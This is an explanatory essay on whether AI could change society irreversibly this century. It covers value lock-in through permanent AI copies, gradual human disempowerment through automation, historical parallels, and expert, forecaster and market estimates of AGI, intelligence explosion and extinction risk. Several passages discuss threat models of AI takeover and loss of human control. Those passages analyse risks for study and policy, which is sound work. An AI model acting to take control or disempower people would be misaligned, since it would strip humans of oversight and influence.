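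Human institutions drift because new members bring their own aims and reinterpret old rules. Once the founders who wrote a constitution die, they can't explain what they meant by it. An AI system that understood their intentions could be an exact, permanent record of them. Officials or other AI systems could start a fresh copy whenever they needed a ruling on a new case, so the system's views would never change.

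Spare copies could also protect the record against damage. If each copy has a 1% chance of being corrupted each year, a single copy has about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years intact. If there are instead eleven copies in different places, and a computer compares them once a year and restores any that differ from the majority, the chance that most of them fail in the same year is about one in two billion. The chance of that happening at any point in a million years is about 0.04%.

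The calculation works only if the copies fail independently. A flaw in the original design would affect all eleven, and a powerful enemy might attack them all at once. The argument therefore depends less on storage than on the assumptions that the AI systems stay loyal to the goals and that no outside power can overthrow the institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set it up. Their argument shows that lock-in may be technically feasible, but not that it's likely.

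Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, published on Cold Takes, he named lock-in as one of the weakest points of his argument and called his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

Robin Hanson makes a more specific objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on Overcoming Bias. The philosopher William MacAskill had warned that the values guiding people's actions might stop changing. Hanson replies that MacAskill confuses two ways this could happen. An immortal power might take over the world and forbid any deviation, or competition might gradually make the most successful values the most common. Hanson says MacAskill's most dramatic predictions concern a takeover. The difference matters because a takeover could depend on a few decisions this century, whereas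 competition might produce the same values whatever anyone decided now.

MacAskill has since described ways choices could become permanent, not all of which require a world ruler. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists settling space, creating the first immortal beings, designing new kinds of beings, and people becoming able to change themselves in lasting ways. For instance, if a star system turned out to be much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settled it first might keep it indefinitely. Another of his posts, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, says explosive progress could bring many such developments in quick succession.

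Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* presents irreversible change this century only as a possibility. It estimates that the variance in how good the future might be will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking control from humans. This estimate is a personal judgement that can't be tested against data, and it implies that most of the uncertainty about how good the future will be would remain.

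### Losing influence without a takeover

People might lose their influence even if no AI system disobeyed and nobody seized power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to workers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence gives people some leverage even when they can't vote.

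Competition could slowly remove people's influence over companies and governments. A company that kept human staff would lose business to rivals that used cheaper and better AI. Workers who lost their wages would have less influence as consumers, and governments would have less reason to listen to them because they would pay less tax. Companies that profited from AI could use the money to lobby for more automation. A country that held back on AI might fall behind its rivals. Each of these decisions could make sense to whoever made it, but together they could leave people with no way to recover their influence.

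Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe version of this outcome. In the mild version, people could be richer than ever but have little say. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence within modern states. In the severe version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford basic necessities.

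Their historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live off income such as oil revenue more than taxes on their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison but claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are better examples of comfort without influence, because oil money has greatly raised living standards there while rulers have allowed little political freedom. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions help if they come first. But Norwegians still pay taxes and run their own government, so Norway can't show what would happen if the state no longer needed them.

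The most doubtful premise is that people would let the process continue. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that singularity scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out protest, political conflict and changes of attitude, any of which could halt or reverse the trend. He borrows a comparison from the historian Alex Roland, that technology is an open door people can choose whether to walk through. *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly argues that people will still be able to vote, regulate AI and redistribute its profits to those who lose their jobs.

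Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution could leave people even more dependent on the state, because their income would come from a government that no longer relied on them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that people might keep their votes and formal authority but lose the expertise to challenge AI systems' decisions.

Jedlička's objection refutes the claim that the drift is inevitable, but it doesn't show that resistance would work. Resistance probably becomes less likely to succeed over time, since workers put little pressure on an employer by striking if AI can already do their work. That is why *Position* urges governments to tax AI use before they lose their reason to do so.

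People may still be able to act in the early stages of the change. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people use chatbots, expects human workers to compete against teams of people and AI before they compete against AI alone. It also distinguishes following a chatbot's advice from losing power in society. Following advice isn't necessarily harmful, though it can be if it distorts someone's view of reality or of what they value. Someone can stop using a chatbot that gives bad advice, but leaving an economy that no longer needs human workers is much harder.

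### Benefits that would last

Irreversible change could also be good. Chan and colleagues write that an intelligence explosion might bring medical cures and cheap, very precise manufacturing years or decades sooner. Once thousands of laboratories know how to make a cure, the knowledge is hard to lose. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and keeping the disease away has not required a new decision each year since. Even this success could be undone if someone released the virus from one of the two laboratories that officially hold it.

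Delaying AI can also do permanent harm. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. If AI made it possible to end the disease five years sooner, it could prevent up to 3 million deaths, which no later breakthrough could reverse. Any case for slowing AI down to keep other options open has to account for these possible deaths.

Abundance might be easier to lose than a cure for a disease. If most people lived on payments from AI companies or a government that no longer needed them, whoever controlled the payments could end them. Lasting prosperity would therefore depend on people keeping some power, such as ownership of the companies or a vote that could remove the government.

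### The Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution was irreversible in some ways and not in others. In the 1780s, the British Parliament could perhaps have banned the new spinning machines. By about 1800, similar machines were running in France and the United States, so no single government could have stopped their spread. From 1811, British textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines to try to reverse the change in their own towns. The government sent soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Reversing the change there was still physically possible, but people with more power prevented it.

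Later, a return to the economy of 1780 would have caused famine in Great Britain. The population rose from about 10.5 million in 1801 to 37 million in 1901, and by then the country imported most of its wheat and paid for it largely by exporting manufactured goods and coal. Some of the damage from industrialization was also physically irreversible, including the loss of species.

People could still change how employers and governments treated them. Parliament limited children's working hours in 1833, trade unions became legal, and more men gained the vote. Factories needed workers and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, so ordinary people kept some bargaining power even though they couldn't get rid of the factories.

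According to Kulveit and colleagues, AI could differ from earlier machines, which took over narrow tasks such as weaving while people moved into work that machines couldn't do. AI that could do nearly all mental work would leave people with much less to move into. If this view is right, the reforms of the nineteenth century are weak evidence that people could correct the effects of AI later. Those reforms are a more reassuring precedent if many jobs continue to need people.

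### Signs that a change is still reversible

Sienicki and Sienicki say that people can hand decisions to AI and still reverse the arrangement if they keep real decision-making rights, alternatives to the AI systems, and institutions able to revise it. A hospital could test whether it can still go back by running a ward without AI for a week. If nobody remembered how to do the work, the hospital would first have to retrain people, and a country where every hospital was in that position might find retraining too expensive.

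A second test is whether human decisions still change what happens. If they do, officials could shut down an AI system if a court ordered an agency to stop using it, and the government's AI systems would follow the new leaders after an election. It would be a bad sign if ministers won votes but couldn't understand or change the laws that AI had drafted, and worse if the government could use force without needing any police officer or soldier to agree.

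Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, and the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI. They also propose measuring how complicated laws have become, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them. None of these figures would be decisive alone. For instance, workers' share of American business output reached a record low in 2026, but it had been falling since long before modern AI.

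Governments also need to see a problem in time to respond. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report how much of their research they have automated, how they supervise AI systems internally, and what has gone wrong. They also want emergency plans prepared, because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. If a legislature took two years to pass and enforce a rule, and companies replaced their AI systems every two months, the systems would have been replaced twelve times by the time the rule took effect.

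## How probable experts think it is

Few published estimates address whether AI will transform society irreversibly by 2100. Most concern one step towards that, such as machines that can do every job, a sudden acceleration of technology, or human extinction. The estimates can therefore differ enormously without contradicting each other. For example, the same person could give an 80% chance to machines that can do every job and a 5% chance to extinction.

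AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has polled AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 round. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, describes the latest round, which researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026.

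The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people whose past predictions were unusually accurate). Its latest long-range forecasts appear in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports what economists and others said about growth. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project revised their own forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026.

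| Source | When asked | Who answered | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | 299 AI researchers | The argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% |
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | 298 AI researchers | Technological progress speeds up dramatically within 2 years of high-level machine intelligence | 20% |
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | 297 AI researchers | The same, within 30 years | 80% |
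| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | 655 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
| Portfolio | December 2024 | AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | High-level machine intelligence is feasible | Even odds by 2042 |
| Portfolio | December 2024 | AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment, with no deadline | 10% |
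| Karger and colleagues | October 2025 to February 2026 | 69 economists | AI progress by 2030 is rapid | 14% |
| Karger and colleagues | October 2025 to February 2026 | 69 economists | US growth by 2050 if progress is rapid | 3.5% a year |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Panel of AI experts | Before 2100, most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | The post's six authors | A superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown | Likely |

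Only the AI Futures Project's forecast came after METR's November assessment of Anthropic.

### AI researchers on an intelligence explosion

The median researcher in the 2023 survey gave roughly even odds that one version of the argument is broadly correct. In that version, the feedback loop makes technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years.

Other respondents estimated the chance that technological progress would accelerate dramatically after the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median estimates were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty.

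These answers were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Over those years, the date by which researchers saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 to 2047. ChatGPT and its successors seem to have led researchers to expect such machines sooner, without changing their views on what would follow.

The survey asked about technology in general, whereas an intelligence explosion only requires years of AI progress to happen in months. That could happen inside a few companies while medicine and manufacturing advanced much more slowly. A researcher who answered 20% might therefore give an intelligence explosion a higher probability.

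Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees largely agreed on how AI systems would come to develop AI by themselves, but not on what would happen afterwards. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep their most capable research systems for internal use. If they do, outside forecasters will increasingly have to rely on old evidence.

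### Estimates of permanent harm

Survey questions about extinction come closest to measuring whether experts expect AI to change society irreversibly, although they leave out permanent improvements. In a 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment within 100 years. The mean was 14% because a minority gave very high estimates.

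The median answer to a version of the question with no deadline rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. The disagreement among researchers is much larger than the change. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more.

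AI specialists in an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The superforecasters' median was about 0.4%. Both figures exclude disempowerment, so they should be lower than the AI Impacts numbers.

IDM also reports an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study counted losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe, and a single hurricane can cost that much.

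In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher publicly warned of human extinction, others from AI companies gave their own estimates. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists several. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's figure isn't directly comparable with Hubinger's, because he might give a far lower one if he thought governments would probably act.

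In 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only a 22% chance of an AI takeover. The first figure is higher because he thought people could also ruin the future in other ways. In September 2026, he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). "Meaningful" could mean 5% or 40%, so it's hard to tell how far his view had moved.

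### What forecasters expect

The median expert and the median superforecaster on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel both gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost.

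Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. They gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, so the implied chance by 2050 is half of that, or 40%. Superforecasters gave a median date of 2047.

The panel also compared AI's likely impact by 2040 with that of earlier developments. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it would rank with electricity, 24% with farming, and 11% with the rise of humans. The last two add up to a 35% chance of an impact at least as great as farming's, compared with 31.5% among superforecasters. In both groups, people who had answered the same question nine months earlier had raised their estimates.

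Farming changed society irreversibly, so a comparable change from AI by 2040 would probably count as a singularity. But the question didn't cover irreversibility or the speed of change, and each person had to decide what it would mean for AI to be as important as farming.

Volunteer forecasters on the website Metaculus have given a median date in the early 2030s for the first general AI system, well before the panel's 2050. Part of the gap comes from the definition. To count on Metaculus, a system must pass academic and coding tests, convince people in a long conversation that it is human, and assemble a complicated model car, but it doesn't have to outperform professionals in every office job.

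Chalmers's estimate from 2010, that human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, now looks cautious beside these.

### Why economists expect so little growth

Davidson concluded in 2021 that explosive economic growth by 2100 was plausible and that economics gave no good reason to dismiss it. Most economists expect much slower growth, even if AI becomes extremely capable. A survey by Karger and colleagues included 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). Respondents were asked to forecast US economic growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030.

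The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that economists gave moderate progress a 47% chance and rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, a 14% chance. That leaves 39% for slow progress. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives the median economist's growth forecasts for 2050 as 2% a year with slow progress, 2.8% with moderate progress and 3.5% with rapid progress. AI experts expected 5.3% with rapid progress, which would double output every 13 years but is still far from explosive growth.

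Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not about how quickly it would arrive. Evidence of faster AI progress might therefore change economists' growth forecasts very little. An economist who held all the median views above would have an average growth forecast of about 2.6% for 2050. If she raised the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 50% because of METR's assessment, and reduced the probabilities of the other two scenarios in proportion, her forecast would rise only to about 3%.

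These are median forecasts, so they don't rule out a small chance of explosive growth. An economist could think there is a 5% chance of 30% growth and still give 3.5% as her median forecast.

Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) defend the economists' view while accepting much of what AI companies expect from the technology. In September 2026, before METR's assessment, they called themselves "extremely bullish on AI" in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* and wrote that an explosion in its capabilities was already happening. They still considered growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and thought 4–5% was a more reasonable guess. They explicitly took no position on 2080 or 2100, so a singularity could still happen this century even if they are right.

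Forecasts from inside the industry are much higher. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying that AI could push growth to around 10–15% a year. They also cite an Anthropic researcher who advised people to plan for the economy doubling in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas take to mean growth of 100% a year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that American output could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under singularity-like conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). Reaching that level from roughly $32 trillion in 2026 would take growth of about 8% a year, well below explosive growth. According to the same article, about 80% of each group that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like that of 2026.

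### What interest rates and bets imply

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish examined interest rates for signs of what investors expect from AI. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer in thirty years, because an extra dollar will mean little to them by then, and they have no reason to save if they expect to be dead. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract lenders.

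In the standard model, the interest rate after inflation is

*ρ* + *θg*

where *ρ* (rho) is people's impatience, *g* is the growth of their consumption, and *θ* (theta) here measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as they get richer. If *ρ* is 1% and *θ* is 1, growth of 2% a year implies an interest rate of 3%, while growth of 30% implies 31%. A constant 2% annual chance of extinction would add about two points.

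Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in 2023 that long-term rates were far too low for investors to expect either outcome within thirty years. They also found that countries with higher expected growth tended to have higher real interest rates, as the model predicts.

The method can provide strong evidence against the view that a singularity is nearly certain, but only weak evidence against the view that it is possible. Suppose investors see a 20% chance of an early explosion or extinction, after which a bond's payout would be almost worthless to them. They would pay about 20% less for a bond that pays out in thirty years, which would raise its annual yield by only about 0.7 percentage points. Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could easily move yields that much. If investors saw a 50% chance, the yield would rise by 2.3 points, which would be easier to detect. Interest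 rates on thirty-year bonds also provide little evidence about the second half of the century.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields tended to fall. In the model, that would mean investors had become less confident of very rapid growth or less worried about extinction. There were few releases, and other news also moves bond prices, so this is modest evidence against the idea that markets were starting to expect a singularity.

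A more direct number comes from a recent bet on whether American output per person will rise by at least 15% in a year by the end of 2033. Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), so betting on the rise breaks even if its chance is 20%. The bet measures growth from the previous peak, so a recovery from a recession wouldn't be enough. But one bet reflects the opinions of very few people, and winning money is less attractive if everyone is about to become rich.

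### What changed after METR's assessment

The AI Futures Project made the largest published change. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's January 2029, and Eli Lifland's January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would happen after October 2070.

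By November, all six contributors to the group's new forecast thought a more demanding milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, would probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would choose automated researchers with no people over the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

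METR's assessment was the main reason. From its figures, the group calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even in its most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, the group had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

The group projected the new figures forward in several ways. Extending Anthropic's reports of how much research it has automated put the arrival of a superhuman researcher in late 2027. Extending Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity put it in mid-2028. The group also kept only the simulated histories from its earlier model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, and these put it in February 2027.

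The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use data from one company. The February date also depends on the few, unusual simulations that predicted such a large speed-up. The 1.7 figure is uncertain too. If AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, as METR tentatively guessed, METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 implies that AI multiplies the pace by between 1.2 and 2.1. The authors said they had published quickly and that their model might contain errors, but they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

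The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If someone thought there was a 60% chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 under that assumption, and a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, their overall forecast would be 42%.

Others reacted differently to the same assessment. Cotra judged that Anthropic had already passed "dramatic acceleration", though that judgement gives no date for full automation. Naam still doubted that full automation was near, and Garicano and Imas pointed to higher spending.

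### A worked example

We can make a rough calculation from the surveys by multiplying the panel's 80% chance of AGI before 2100 by the 2023 survey's chance of an intelligence explosion once high-level machine intelligence exists.

| Answer from the 2023 survey | Calculation | Chance of AGI before 2100, followed by an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive progress within 2 years: 20% | 0.8 × 0.2 | 16% |
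| Explosion argument broadly correct: about 50% | 0.8 × 0.5 | 40% |
| Explosive progress within 30 years: 80% | 0.8 × 0.8 | 64% |

All three answers come from the same survey, but the result in the last row is four times as high as the result in the first. The middle answer was a range, 41–60%, so its result is also a range, 33–48%.

The 64% also includes explosions after 2100, since AGI might arrive in 2090 and progress might explode twenty years later. By the panel's figures, the chance of AGI by 2065 is 60% (75% of 80%). Multiplying that by 80% gives a 48% chance of both AGI by 2065 and an explosion by 2095. The chance of an explosion by 2100 is therefore between 48% and 64%, if the rest of the calculation is right.

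However, the two surveys asked about different machines. The panel's AGI has to do office work and is allowed to cost five times as much as a person, whereas high-level machine intelligence has to do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. AGI could exist for years before anyone built high-level machine intelligence, and the 2023 answers don't cover what would happen in the meantime.

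Multiplying medians can also give a number far from the experts' median combined estimate. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance of an intelligence explosion after AGI at 10%, 50% and 90%, respectively. Both medians are 50%, so multiplying them gives 25%. But the experts' combined estimates are 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. We can't correct for this in the real surveys because different people answered each one. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also gave each respondent only one of its three questions about an explosion, so nobody can check whether individuals would answer them consistently.

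None of the results accounts for whether the change would be irreversible. If nine out of ten explosions would be irreversible, the range falls to 14–58%, and if only half would be, it falls to 8–32%. The chance of irreversible change could also be higher than the results, because explosive economic growth could transform society permanently without a sudden explosion in technology.

### How wording changes the answer

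Small differences in a question can change the answer by decades. In December 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task by 2042, but gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 and couldn't explain it. People asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder.

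In the same survey, researchers who named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence gave a median answer of 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years. The published date combines both sets of answers.

The analysis adds more uncertainty because analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). In the fixed-year version, the latest date was usually 50 years ahead. If a respondent gave a 30% chance by then, analysts had to use the fitted curve to estimate when the chance would reach 50%. The reliance on fitted curves matters most for distant dates such as 2098.

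Answers to questions about extinction have been inconsistent. In 2023, one group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI advances would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. Another gave a median of 10% for the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control AI. The second estimate should be lower, because losing control of AI is only one way the first outcome could happen. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

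Even specialists mix up the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) discusses the gap between tasks and occupations but describes high-level machine intelligence as able to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. That much weaker definition comes from a 2012–13 survey reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025). Respondents to that survey gave even odds that such machine intelligence would exist by 2040–2050.

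Experts disagree about what AI can already do. In a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, 22% said AGI already existed and 26% said some AI already improved itself with little human help, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted answered its 2023 survey, and 10% answered the next one. People with strong opinions about the future of AI may have been more likely to reply. The survey also invites people who publish at academic venues. Leading companies now publish less there, so the survey probably includes too few of the researchers who work most closely with the newest systems.

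*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event (2026)* reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median estimate of around 50% for the probability of extinction or disempowerment before the discussion began. The AI researchers' median on a similar question was 5%. Much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend, though the audience also answered more than two years later and the wording was slightly different.

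Money may influence forecasts too. Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, suspects that AI experts expect more growth than economists do partly because they are promoting their own industry. Employees with shares in AI companies gain if investors expect explosive growth. This explains their predictions of extinction less well, since such warnings could bring regulation or frighten investors. The AI Futures Project has a different interest. It wants companies to pause or slow AI development, and a forecast for 2027 makes that more urgent. These interests are a reason to check the forecasters' evidence, but they don't show that the forecasts are wrong.

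### Too early, then too late

Early forecasters were often far too optimistic. In 1965, Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and Vinge expected the technology to create superhuman intelligence by 2023.

More recent forecasters have often been too cautious. In 2016, AI researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years. Eight years later, they gave even odds of it within 18 years, so the expected wait had shrunk by 27 years when only eight had passed. Cotra also shortened her forecast. In 2020, she gave even odds of transformative AI by about 2050, and two years later she moved the date to about 2040.

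Forecasts about mathematics are easier to check. In 2023, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems worthy of a top journal within 22 years, and of solving famous unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize problems within 27 years. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that an AI system had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes. If the proof holds up, the 27-year forecast was more than twenty years too late.

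In spring 2026, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted the length of the longest task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already estimated 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos.

These recent errors all concern what AI can do in tests or in mathematics, so they are a good reason to expect AGI sooner than the surveys suggest, but they don't show that economists have underestimated the effect on growth. Mathematicians can publish an AI system's proof the day it appears, but economic growth also depends on physical work such as construction, where builders still have to wait for concrete to set.
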